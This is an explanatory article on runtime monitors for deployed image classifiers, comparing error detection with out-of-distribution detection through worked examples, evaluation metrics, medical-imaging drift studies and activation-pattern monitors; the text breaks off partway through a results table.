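# Error Detection and Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deployed Neural Networks: Where They Overlap

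## Runtime monitors and the two things they look for

A runtime monitor accepts or rejects each output of a deployed neural network while the network runs. A rejection triggers a fallback. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of a self-driving car that relies more on its other sensors and a diagnosis system that hands the case to a doctor. Many vision systems have no such check and act on any confident prediction. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) points out that confident mistakes then spread silently.

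Some runtime monitors are designed to catch errors, which are outputs that differ from the correct answer. Others are designed to catch out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different distribution than the training data. The same techniques often serve both purposes, which makes it easy to mistake success at one for success at the other.

### From image to answer

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which takes a list of numbers and computes a new list for the next layer. Each number in the new list is the activation of one neuron. It is typically a weighted sum of the previous layer's numbers, with a simple operation applied to the sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. The numbers that an inner layer computes for an input are called the input's features.

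Take a classifier with three classes: cat, dog and rabbit. Suppose its inner layers reduce a photograph to two features, 2 and 1. (Real networks use far more; one common image model has 768 in its last inner layer.) The final layer computes one weighted sum per class:

- cat: 1 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 2
- dog: 0 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 1
- rabbit: 1 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 0

These raw class scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

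$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$. The exponentials of 2, 1 and 0 are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, with a sum of 11.11, so softmax gives 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for rabbit. The network outputs "cat".

Only the differences between logits affect this result, so logits of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same three numbers. Softmax also divides a total of 1 among the network's classes, leaving nothing for "none of these". The network therefore classifies a photograph of an aeroplane as a cat, a dog or a rabbit, sometimes with very high probability. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, trained networks to read handwritten digits and fed one of them 10,000 pictures of clothing. For about 4,000 of them, the network gave some digit a probability between 0.95 and 1.

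### Why errors are invisible in operation

Errors are easy to find on a test set, where every image comes with its correct label, but in operation there are no labels. Conventional software is often easier to monitor because a checker can measure the system's state and test whether a required property holds. To check a camera system in the same way, a monitor would need to know whether there is a pedestrian in the road, which is what the network is used to determine.

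A monitor therefore has to rely on indirect signs. Cheng and colleagues list four sources: a second sensor, domain knowledge such as the laws of motion, consistency between successive outputs, and the network's own decision mechanism. The first three can be used to check any perception software. The fourth involves reading the activations and scores inside the network, so it is specific to neural networks, and most of the monitors discussed below use it.

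### Four images, two targets

Consider a classifier that can output only "cat" or "dog", trained on clear photographs of both. Four images arrive.

| Image | Network's output | Target: errors | Target: OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | cat | accept | accept |
| Clear cat | dog | reject | accept |
| Foggy dog | dog | accept | reject |
| Aeroplane | dog | reject | reject |

The two targets are the same for the first cat and the aeroplane. They differ for the misclassified cat, which is in-distribution, and for the foggy dog, which is unfamiliar but classified correctly.

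Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, call error detection "out-of-model-scope" detection. A network's model scope is the set of inputs on which it is correct. With a better network, the second row may change to "accept", but the OOD column stays the same because it depends only on the training data. Other papers use the names failure prediction, misclassification detection or selective classification, usually for in-distribution inputs.

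Guérin and colleagues regard detecting errors as a monitor's real goal and OOD detection as a proxy for it. Zhu and colleagues add that errors on familiar inputs matter in practice because most of what a deployed system receives comes from classes it knows, and it still gets some of that wrong. But finding unfamiliar inputs has other uses, and Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, mention collecting data on new kinds of object and building systems that keep learning. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, keep both targets and give each its own score and threshold, so the system accepts a prediction only if it passes both an OOD check and a correctness check.

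### New classes and covariate shift

The foggy dog and the aeroplane are both OOD inputs, but only the aeroplane guarantees an error. It is a new-class input, meaning its true class is not among those the network can output, so every answer is wrong. Fog is an example of covariate shift, a change in how inputs look that leaves the correct label unchanged, so the network may still classify the dog correctly.

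Covariate shift changes $P(x)$, the distribution of images, but not $P(y|x)$, the distribution of labels given an image. New classes add labels that had probability zero in training, which much of the literature calls semantic shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent. A bicycle that the system has no category for is an example of semantic shift, and driving at night is an example of covariate shift. Many test sets have both shifts. *COOkeD* (2025) uses "far-OOD" for data sets whose classes are new and whose images also look different, which makes them easier to detect than "near-OOD" sets, where only the classes are new.

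Covariate shift is a matter of degree. Guérin and colleagues brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and then 37.9% as the brightness increased. There is no clear point in that sequence at which the images stop being in-distribution. The boundary is sharper for new classes, but some images are still ambiguous. Yang and colleagues note that "lakeside" is a class in the standard ImageNet training set and "basin" is not, yet many photographs could carry either label.

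Researchers disagree on whether covariate shift should count as OOD, as *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) observed. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark covering some 40 detection methods, treats a blurry dog as in-distribution because a classifier ought to recognise it. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) counts both new classes and covariate shift as OOD. Under the OpenOOD convention, the foggy dog in the table above would read "accept" in both columns. From here on, OOD includes both kinds of shift, with "new-class" or "covariate shift" added wherever a result depends on the kind.

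Test sets for monitors often include adversarial attacks as well. These are images that someone has altered, usually imperceptibly, to make the network fail.

### From training data to a decision

According to Guérin and colleagues, monitors for either target follow the same workflow but differ in how researchers evaluate them. The designer first fits the monitor on the training data, typically by running the data through the trained network and summarising the resulting features. This step usually includes no examples of bad inputs, so the monitor describes only normal ones. When a new input arrives, the monitor scores how well the input matches that description. It accepts the network's output if the score reaches a threshold and rejects it otherwise.

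A score read directly from the softmax output needs no fitting, and some monitors output only yes or no, without a score. The threshold, if there is one, is usually set so that the monitor accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs.

### Measuring a monitor

The following example uses invented counts to show how the standard measures work. A monitor has scored 200 inputs, 100 in-distribution and 100 from new classes. A high score means the input looks normal.

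| Score | In-distribution, output correct | In-distribution, output wrong | New-class, output always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 76 | 4 | 10 |
| Middle | 11 | 4 | 20 |
| Low | 3 | 2 | 70 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Suppose the monitor rejects all 75 inputs in the low band. *Precision* is the share of its rejections that were justified, and *recall* is the share of inputs it should reject that it does reject. If the target is OOD inputs, precision is 70/75 (93%) and recall is 70/100 (70%). If the target is errors, precision is 72/75 (96%) and recall is 72/110 (65%). On in-distribution inputs, the monitor catches 2 of the 10 errors. Low recall on errors is a safety problem because wrong outputs get through, and low precision reduces availability because the system discards good outputs.

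*FPR95* is the share of OOD inputs a monitor accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better. A monitor that rejects the low band accepts 95 of the 100 in-distribution inputs and 30 of the 100 new-class inputs, so its FPR95 is 30%.

*AUROC* does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores in the table have an AUROC of 0.90 for ranking in-distribution inputs above new-class inputs, and 0.73 for ranking correct outputs above wrong ones among in-distribution inputs.

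Precision depends heavily on the mixture of inputs. If the same monitor received 10,000 in-distribution inputs and only 100 new-class inputs, it would reject about 500 in-distribution inputs and 70 new-class ones, and its precision as an OOD detector would drop from 93% to 12%. Its recall on OOD inputs, AUROC and FPR95 would not change.

Published FPR95 figures also need care because papers disagree about which class is "positive", as Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) found in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, the 2017 paper that introduced ODIN (a score computed from softmax outputs), treats in-distribution images as positive, which yields the definition above. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD images as positive. Read literally, their FPR95 is instead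 the share of in-distribution images rejected when the threshold catches 95% of the OOD ones.

A detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the threshold a system uses. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN on a CIFAR-10 network with one threshold for all OOD data, set to reject 5% of in-distribution images. The detector missed 4.3% of the images from Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs (AUROC 0.99), and 50.9% of the images from SVHN, a set of house numbers (AUROC 0.90).

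Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, studied how to choose the threshold, using four monitoring techniques and three image data sets, with nine kinds of threat for each. Tuning on samples of the threat that the monitor would later face worked best. But a monitor exists largely to handle what its designers did not foresee, and designers who had such samples would normally add them to the training data. Mixing in samples of other threats was no substitute. When the threat was unknown, it was better to tune on in-distribution data alone, balancing recall on errors against the share of correct outputs accepted. The tuning criterion can also cause problems. When the researchers first maximised F1, a common average of precision and recall, 116 of 864 runs produced a threshold that rejected every input in the evaluation set.

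### "Coverage", and the three families of monitor

The word "coverage" has two unrelated meanings in this literature. One comes from software testing, where code coverage measures how much of a program the tests have executed. *DeepXplore* (2017) applied this idea to neural networks as neuron coverage, and showed that a handful of inputs could execute 100% of a network's code while covering less than 34% of its neurons. *RobOT* (2021) defines a neuron as covered if at least one test input pushes its activation above a set threshold. In selective classification, coverage is the share of inputs that the system accepts. Shin and Kim plot the error rate among accepted outputs against coverage in this sense, and Li and colleagues define it as the share of in-distribution samples accepted. From here on, "coverage" refers only to activations, and "acceptance rate" refers to the share of inputs accepted.

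Coverage-based monitors reject an input when it produces activations that the training data rarely or never produced. Distance-based monitors reject an input when its features lie far from those of the training data. Confidence-based monitors reject an input when a score computed from the network's output is low. The simplest such score is the largest softmax value, which is 0.67 in the cat example.

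Papers usually present coverage-based and distance-based techniques as OOD detectors. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) instead propose reserving that label for monitors that examine only the input and its metadata, and classing any monitor that uses the network's features or outputs as an error monitor. They argue that an unusual pattern inside the network may come from an unusual input or from the network processing an ordinary one incorrectly, and that the pattern alone is not enough to determine which.

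## Why a network's errors and its unfamiliar inputs are different sets

Each of the two monitoring targets corresponds to a set of inputs, and Guérin and colleagues define both sets formally. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of all possible inputs, $f$ the deployed network and $\Omega(x)$ the correct answer for an input $x$. The model scope of $f$ is the set of inputs that $f$ gets right:

$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x \in \mathcal{X} \mid f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

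A perfect error monitor, or out-of-model-scope detector, accepts every input in $\mathcal{D}_f$ and rejects all others.

The in-distribution domain, $\mathcal{D}_{ID}$, contains every input drawn from the distribution that produced the training data, so its definition does not depend on $f$. A perfect OOD detector accepts every input in $\mathcal{D}_{ID}$ and rejects all others.

### The four combinations

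An input can be in-distribution or OOD, and the network's output for it can be correct or wrong. A perfect OOD detector has these effects in the four cases:

| | Output correct | Output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | Accepts a good output | Accepts an error, which reduces safety |
| OOD | Rejects a good output, which reduces availability | Rejects an error |

A perfect error monitor would do the opposite in the top right and bottom left cells.

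A network can make in-distribution errors even on its training data. Guérin and colleagues used one network trained on CIFAR-10 that misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Those images are in-distribution under any definition, so an OOD detector that accepts them is working as designed.

A network cannot correctly classify an OOD input from a new class, but it often correctly classifies one with a mild covariate shift. Existing OOD detectors reject many of these correct outputs. Yang and colleagues set seven detectors to reject 75% of a collection of new-class images, then counted the correct outputs that each one discarded. All seven discarded a much larger share of correct outputs on covariate-shifted images than on ordinary ImageNet photographs. On ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage, correctly classified images tended to get detector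 scores about as low as those of new-class images, or lower.

### Scope depends on the network

Retraining or replacing a network changes its model scope but not the in-distribution domain. Dang and colleagues used two networks of different design for each of their data sets. The two reached 93% and 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and both reached 73% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The two CIFAR-100 networks may still differ in scope, because the 27% of images that each gets wrong may not be the same images. A perfect OOD detector would flag the same inputs for both networks.

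Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, also define a monitor's target in terms of the deployed network. They label a test image +1 if the network classifies it correctly and −1 if it does not, whatever the cause of the error. Under this definition, a monitor should accept a sketch of a dog if the network recognises it and reject the same sketch if it does not.

From this point of view, the older conventions for covariate shift are assumptions about which images the network classifies correctly. Some researchers treat every shifted image as OOD. Averly and Chao show that this is the right target only for a network that classifies all in-distribution images correctly and all shifted images wrongly. Others treat every shifted image as in-distribution, which is right only for a network that classifies both kinds of image without error. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness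 and Out-of-Distribution*, a 2024 paper on changes in lighting and camera settings, also considers both conventions too rough.

Training a network to recognise unfamiliar inputs can also reduce the range of inputs it classifies correctly. In outlier exposure, for example, the network learns to spread its probability evenly over all classes when it receives images from a separate outlier set. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained one CIFAR-10 network normally and another with outlier exposure. The network trained with outlier exposure was better at detecting most of the new-class test sets, but its accuracy on covariate-shifted images was more than 10% lower, so the training had turned some correct outputs into errors.

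### Where "out-of-distribution" begins

Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 images in steps, and there is no clear point at which the images become OOD. Every choice of boundary has a drawback. The network is right on four-fifths of the first brightened set, so a perfect OOD detector discards those correct outputs if the set counts as OOD, and accepts the remaining wrong ones if OOD begins one step later.

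One could call a set of images out-of-distribution (OOD) when the network's accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. Guérin and colleagues consider this definition and find it unambiguous once the level is chosen. But whether a set is OOD then depends on the network, and the definition cannot be used to classify individual inputs as OOD because it applies to sets of images.

Even ordinary test images are less clearly in-distribution than they seem. Guérin and colleagues conclude that only the training images are unambiguously in-distribution. They cite a 2021 result by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun that test images almost never lie within the convex hull of the training images, which is the set of all their weighted averages. Networks therefore have to extrapolate on test data too.

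In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can fix an absolute boundary between in-distribution and OOD inputs in advance, because that would require a perfect OOD detector. They instead define the boundary separately for each data set. For a skin-lesion classifier trained on clean photographs, for example, they count photographs with ink marks or colour charts as OOD.

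Most benchmarks use a simpler convention that treats the matching test set as in-distribution and some other data set as OOD. This can mislabel images even when the OOD set is supposed to contain only new classes. *In or Out?* (2023) describes a manual check of 400 random images from each of the OOD sets most often paired with ImageNet. In two sets, Places and Species, more than half of the images showed objects from ImageNet classes. For example, Places has a class called "hayfield", and ImageNet has one called "hay". In the two cleanest sets, the shares were 2.5% and 4.9%.

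Safety engineers also use the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which a system is supposed to work safely. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates it with a traffic-sign detector for European roads. A Chinese sign is outside the domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but may have too few training examples for the network to learn it. The network may also fail to learn a sign because of the training settings its developers chose. The paper counts all three cases as OOD in some sense, although the last is an in-distribution error in the terms used here. Its broad definition puts such errors and unfamiliar inputs under one name, but a system still has to detect both.

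Model scope has a sharper boundary, but only where the correct answer is clear. Guérin and colleagues ask whether one image, washed out at the strongest brightness level, still shows a dog. If people cannot agree on the correct answer $\Omega(x)$, they cannot agree on whether the output is an error.

### A perfect OOD detector, scored on errors

No flawless OOD detector exists, but Guérin and colleagues simulated one to see how many of a network's errors it would catch. They knew which of their test images came from the OOD sets, so they used those labels as the detector's decisions and compared them with the network's actual errors.

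The researchers paired each of three in-distribution data sets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the SVHN house numbers) with nine OOD sets. Three of the nine contained new classes, three contained the original test images after brightening, blurring or pixelation, and three contained adversarial versions of the test images, with a different attack used for each set. They ran all 27 pairings on two network designs, making 54 runs.

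On new classes, the simulated detector had a precision of 1, since every output it rejected was wrong. Its median recall on errors over the 18 new-class runs was below 0.93, so in most of those runs it missed more than 7% of the network's errors. Recall was lower still for covariate shift and adversarial attacks, and precision also fell because the networks classified many of the altered images correctly.

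The simulated detector made no mistakes at OOD detection, so every error it missed was on an in-distribution input. The 0.93 therefore depends on how often the networks failed on in-distribution images and how many of those images the test contained. It does not measure the performance of any real monitor, and it would change with a different mix of inputs.

### How the mix of inputs changes recall

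Suppose a share $p$ of all inputs is OOD. Let $e_{out}$ be the network's error rate on OOD inputs and $e_{in}$ its error rate on in-distribution inputs. A perfect OOD detector catches all errors on OOD inputs, which make up $p \cdot e_{out}$ of the total, and misses all errors on in-distribution inputs, which make up $(1-p) \cdot e_{in}$. Its recall on errors is

$$\text{recall} = \frac{p \cdot e_{out}}{p \cdot e_{out} + (1-p) \cdot e_{in}}$$

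and its precision is $e_{out}$, whatever the mix.

A network gets every input from a new class wrong, so $e_{out}$ is 1 when all OOD inputs come from new classes. If the network also gets 6% of in-distribution inputs wrong and half of all inputs are OOD, a perfect OOD detector's recall on errors is 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.03), or 94%. If only 1% of inputs are OOD, its recall falls to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0594), or 14%. Most errors are on in-distribution inputs when less than 5.7% of inputs are OOD.

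The formula is consistent with the experiment. Dang and colleagues published test accuracies for DenseNet and ResNet networks from the same source as those in the experiment. With those accuracies and equal numbers of in-distribution and new-class images, the formula would give a recall of about 0.93 on CIFAR-10, 0.90 on SVHN and 0.79 on CIFAR-100, with a median of about 0.90.

The brightness figures show a case where the network can still be right on OOD inputs. Here $e_{in}$ is 6.3%, and each row treats one kind of input as the only OOD data.

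| OOD inputs | Precision on errors | Recall if 50% are OOD | Recall if 1% are OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| New classes | 100% | 94% | 14% |
| Brightened, accuracy 37.9% | 62% | 91% | 9% |
| Brightened, accuracy 55.2% | 45% | 88% | 7% |
| Brightened, accuracy 80.4% | 20% | 76% | 3% |

In the last row, four out of five rejected outputs are correct, and with 1% OOD inputs the detector still misses 97% of the errors.

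Improving the network can raise or lower these numbers. If the in-distribution error rate fell from 6% to 1%, and 1% of inputs came from new classes, a perfect OOD detector would catch 50% of errors instead of 14%. But if the network got better at classifying brightened images, both precision and recall would fall, as the lower rows show. OOD detection is therefore a good substitute for error detection when a network is reliable on familiar inputs and fails on unfamiliar ones.

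Benchmarks rarely show this dependence. According to Li, Sha and colleagues, existing metrics mostly treat in-distribution and OOD data separately, and few researchers evaluate a system on both together, though doing so would be more realistic.

### The argument that OOD detection is a proxy

Guérin and colleagues conclude that OOD detection is only a proxy for what a monitor should do. Their argument has five steps:

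1. A runtime monitor exists to stop wrong outputs before they cause harm.
2. It should therefore reject the outputs for inputs outside the model scope and accept the rest.
3. OOD detection rejects inputs outside the in-distribution domain instead, on the assumption that a network is good on data like its training data and bad on other data.
4. That assumption fails in both directions, since networks make errors on familiar inputs and give correct outputs on unfamiliar ones.
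5. A proxy is useful when the real target is hard to measure, but with a labelled test set, anyone can run the network and count its errors.

Researchers should therefore judge monitors by the errors they catch. In the same experiments, how six real monitors compared on OOD detection did not reliably predict how they compared on error detection. Most OOD detectors can serve as error monitors without modification. Guérin and colleagues propose keeping OOD inputs in the test data and changing only the definition of a correct rejection.

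Some work on OOD detection describes its purpose in much the same way. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) describes the aim as filtering out samples for which the model cannot make proper predictions, and assumes that the classifier is reliable on in-distribution data. If that were true, there would be no in-distribution errors and a perfect OOD detector would catch every error. *TrustLoRA* (2025), a paper on detecting failures under distribution shift, drops this assumption and criticizes OOD detection because it "blindly accepts" misclassified inputs from known classes.

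The argument depends most on its first step, because anyone who wants a monitor for a purpose other than catching errors can accept the rest and still prefer OOD detection. The replies below are either objections to that step or attempts to narrow the gap between the two targets.

### New classes

Every new-class input belongs to both sets, because the network cannot answer it correctly. Guérin and colleagues accept this, and Averly and Chao reject all new-class inputs under their definition. Researchers who restrict "OOD" to new classes, as the OpenOOD benchmark does, avoid half of the objection, because a perfect detector of new classes never discards a correct output.

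Restricting "out-of-distribution" to new-class inputs does nothing about in-distribution errors. If 1% of inputs belong to new classes and the network misclassifies 6% of the rest, a perfect new-class detector still misses 86% of errors. The restriction also makes covariate-shifted images count as in-distribution. The network makes more errors on these images than on clean ones, and accepting any of those errors then counts as correct.

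Rejecting only new classes is also hard when images of known classes look different from the training images. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, *TrustLoRA* reports that such covariate shift made it difficult to tell known classes from new ones. A detector may then reject many shifted images that the network classifies correctly.

A system that must handle both new classes and ordinary mistakes may need more than one score. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) compares several formal definitions of the best strategy for accepting or rejecting inputs when some are OOD. It proves that all the definitions lead to the same class of strategies, and contrasts this class with existing OOD methods, which output a single uncertainty score.

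### Correct outputs without assurance

A more serious disagreement concerns unfamiliar inputs that the network happens to get right. Under the proxy argument, rejecting them is a loss, but an output can be correct even when no one had good reason to rely on it.

Safety engineering is largely about having reasons to rely on a system's outputs. Before deployment, engineers write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a specified use. Hodge and colleagues stress that the safety case's claims are conditional on the operational design domain, and that nobody can assume the guarantees hold outside it. A test accuracy of 93.7% on ordinary photographs therefore gives no reason to rely on a network's output for a heavily brightened one, even if that output turns out to be correct.

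The distinction between errors and unfamiliar inputs predates the proxy argument. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) separates the task of rejecting inputs that the network will probably mislabel from that of rejecting inputs outside the source distribution. It aims to do the second, because the network's outputs for such inputs may be unreliable.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses the term "out-of-model-scope" differently from Guérin and colleagues. It defines an input as in scope if the network's internal representation contains the meaningful features that the network's final stage relies on. If those features are absent, the system should discard the prediction. An input can therefore be out of scope even when the network's output is confident and accurate, because the network produced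 that output without the features that would justify it.

This reply changes the verdict on only one of the four combinations, the OOD input with a correct output. At the strongest brightness level, a monitor that rejects everything stops about 62 errors and discards about 38 correct outputs per 100 images. Discarding those 38 is a loss under the proxy argument, but under the assurance view the system should not have used them anyway. Which view is more reasonable depends on how much it matters to lose an output and on whether someone must justify the system's reliability in advance.

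The reply does not justify accepting in-distribution errors or ending assurance where the training distribution ends. Engineers can test a network on mildly brightened images, measure an accuracy of 80.4% and decide whether that is good enough for the intended use. Assurance should cover the range of inputs on which they have tested the network and found its performance acceptable, which may be wider or narrower than the training data.

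### Missing labels

The last step of the proxy argument relies on labelled data. The survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) notes that checking a model's outputs after deployment is often infeasible for lack of correct answers.

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (2024), Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues explain why a network's errors are hard to measure in hospitals. A diagnosis may arrive weeks or months after the scan, and expert labels are expensive. Software can extract labels from written reports, but it may become less accurate when the patient population changes, which is when the hospital needs it. Checking whether new scans resemble old ones requires no diagnosis.

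The advantage is smaller when testing a monitor before deployment, because testing an OOD detector also requires labels that say which inputs are OOD. Researchers usually base these labels on the data set each image came from. This takes little work, but the check of Places and Species showed that the labels can be wrong for more than half of the images. Error labels often take little work too, since every output on a new-class image is wrong and an artificially blurred dog normally keeps the label "dog". They take more work mainly for natural shifts, such as scans from a new hospital, where an expert must supply the correct answers.

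For either target, recall measured on a labelled test set applies only to the kinds of input in that set and their proportions there. Both may differ from what the system receives later, yet Dang and colleagues point out that the few studies of how to choose a threshold typically assume that runtime data resemble the training data. A lack of labels is a good reason to watch for unfamiliar inputs when nothing better is available. This uses OOD detection as a proxy for errors, so it does not contradict Guérin and colleagues.

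### Alarms that prompt a check

Detecting a change in the inputs can be useful even when no output is wrong. Alarms for such changes usually compare a recent batch of inputs with an earlier one, so they are not used to decide whether to accept an individual output.

Kore and colleagues studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 in a three-site hospital system in Ontario. A network classified the X-rays for 14 conditions. They compared batches of X-rays over time, using both a compressed description of the images and the network's outputs. Their method detected the arrival of COVID-19, with a delay, while the network's average AUROC stayed roughly stable. The alarm correctly indicated that the patients had changed, but it would have been false as a warning of declining performance.

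The paper describes several uses for such a report. A hospital can save money by paying for new labels only when its inputs have changed, and then decide whether to retrain the network or take it offline. It can also correct its quality checks. Suppose it tests the network every month on 90 men and 10 women because that matches its patients. If the patient proportions reverse and the network is worse on women, overall performance falls, but the monthly check keeps giving the old result until someone updates the sample.

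These alarms can be slow. In one simulation, the researchers gradually increased the share of male patients. The method detected the change once the increase reached 40% when it used batches of 4,000 images, but never detected it with batches of 500. A small hospital may need months to collect 4,000 X-rays, so such an alarm cannot replace a monitor that checks each output.

An alarm also doesn't show that performance has fallen. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a construction that changes a network's features but not its outputs. If the cat, dog and rabbit classifier had a third feature with a weight of zero in all three sums, changing that feature from 1 to 1,000 would make the features very unlike those of the training data, but the logits would stay at 2, 1 and 0.

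Real networks have many directions like this. If the final layer computes $z = Wh + b$ from features $h$, then adding any $\delta$ with $W\delta = 0$ leaves $z$ unchanged. The two chest X-ray networks in the study each had 1,024 features and 18 outputs, which left a 1,013-dimensional space of such changes. The researchers applied changes of three sizes to each network, and no output changed by more than about $4 \times 10^{-14}$. A monitor that compared batches of features still raised an alarm in all six cases, while one that compared five of the logits raised none.

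The researchers then altered the images themselves in 30 ways, including blur, noise and rotation. The feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the logit monitor in 52%. They also tested which signals predicted harm, measured by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true labels. The feature signals predicted the worsening in this score no better than a simple average from other kinds of alteration, while three signals based on outputs did better. However, a feature signal was the best predictor of a different measure of harm, the loss in AUROC.

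Neither network had reached the quality level that the researchers set beforehand. They repeated the test with two networks that were more accurate, and the feature monitor again raised an alarm in all six cases where the outputs had not changed.

*Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) takes the stricter position that drift matters operationally only insofar as it affects performance. In its data from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, performance improved for some conditions, such as atelectasis (a partial collapse of the lung), but also became more variable. Badea and colleagues instead match the response to the type of alarm. A change in features may justify checking the scanner, the image processing or the source of the data. Human review, recalibration or a return to an earlier version of the network requires an alarm designed to track harm.

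## Coverage-based monitors: checking for activations never seen in training

Coverage-based monitors are based on the idea from software testing that code no test has executed may contain bugs the tests could not have revealed. If the same is true of neural networks, errors should be more common when activations differ from those seen in training, and a monitor that detects new activations should catch errors as well as unfamiliar inputs.

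### Neuron coverage in software testing

Testers who use DeepXplore's neuron coverage try to expose misclassifications by finding inputs that activate neurons no earlier test has activated. *DeepGauge* (2018) refined this measure using the values neurons produce on training data. One of its criteria, k-multisection coverage, divides the range of a neuron's values into k intervals and counts how many the tests reach.

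*NPC* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) summarises several studies that found little connection between coverage measures and errors. Harel-Canada and colleagues found that neuron coverage had no strong or positive correlation with defect detection. Li and colleagues found that existing criteria could not reliably distinguish between equally large sets of natural images on which networks had different error rates. Dong and colleagues found only a limited correlation between coverage and robustness. Part of the problem is that neuron coverage describes each neuron coarsely, as either activated or not. In some networks, a few inputs activate every neuron, and further tests cannot raise the score.

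Xie and colleagues report more encouraging results. They identify the neurons in each layer that contribute most to an output and treat them as a path through the network. Masking the neurons on these paths changed the network's answers in 98.9% of cases on average, so the paths matter to the decision. A coverage measure based on the paths could distinguish test sets of the same size that contained different numbers of natural errors.

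*Testing DNN Image Classifiers for Confusion & Bias Errors* (Tian, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool that computes how often each neuron is active for each predicted class. If two classes have very similar activation frequencies, the tool reports that the network probably confuses them. It needs no correct labels to produce these reports, which had an average precision of 72.6%. The tool can flag a pair such as "skier" and "mountain", but it does not identify which photographs of skiers the network gets wrong.

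All these findings concern whole test sets or whole classes, but a runtime monitor has to judge one input at a time, so the findings do not show whether it will catch errors.

### Activation patterns

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, built a monitor that uses only the on/off states of neurons. Many networks apply ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. After ReLU, a neuron is on (1) if its value is positive and off (0) if it is zero. A layer of 40 neurons therefore produces a 40-bit word for each input, called the input's activation pattern.

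The monitor works as follows:

1. After training, the designer runs the training images through the network again and keeps those that it classifies correctly.
2. For each class $c$, the designer stores the patterns that these images produce at a layer near the output. This set is $Z_c^0$.
3. The designer enlarges each set by adding every pattern that differs from a stored one in at most $\gamma$ bits. The number of differing bits is the Hamming distance $H$.
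4. In operation, the monitor looks up the new input's pattern in the set for the class that the network has just output. It raises a warning if the pattern is missing.

The enlarged set is

$$Z_c^{\gamma} = \{p \mid H(p, p') \le \gamma \text{ for some } p' \in Z_c^0\}$$

With three neurons and the stored pattern 001, setting $\gamma = 1$ adds 101, 011 and 000. With 40 neurons, each stored pattern expands to 41 patterns at $\gamma = 1$ and 821 at $\gamma = 2$, out of about 1.1 trillion possible patterns.

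The sets can become large, so the researchers store them in binary decision diagrams, which are graphs that branch on one bit at a time and merge branches that lead to the same result. A lookup follows a single path, so it takes at most one step per monitored neuron, however many patterns the set contains. In practice the diagrams handle only about 200 neurons. For wider layers, the researchers monitor only the neurons with the most influence on the class score. In the last layer before the output, a neuron's influence is usually the weight that connects it to that score.

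If $\gamma$ is too small, the monitor rejects inputs that differ only trivially from the training data, while a value that is too large makes it accept almost everything. The researchers raise $\gamma$ step by step on labelled validation images until a warning indicates that a misclassification is likely. They therefore use classification errors to tune a monitor that detects unfamiliar patterns.

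### How many errors the patterns catch

The researchers tested the monitor on a network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The monitor checked the network's last hidden layer, which had 40 neurons. The network misclassified 1.19% of the validation images. All the images were in-distribution, so a perfect OOD detector would have caught none of these errors.

| $\gamma$ | Images flagged | Precision on errors | Recall on errors | Error rate among accepted outputs |
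|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% | 0.40% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% | 0.77% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 16% | 1.01% |

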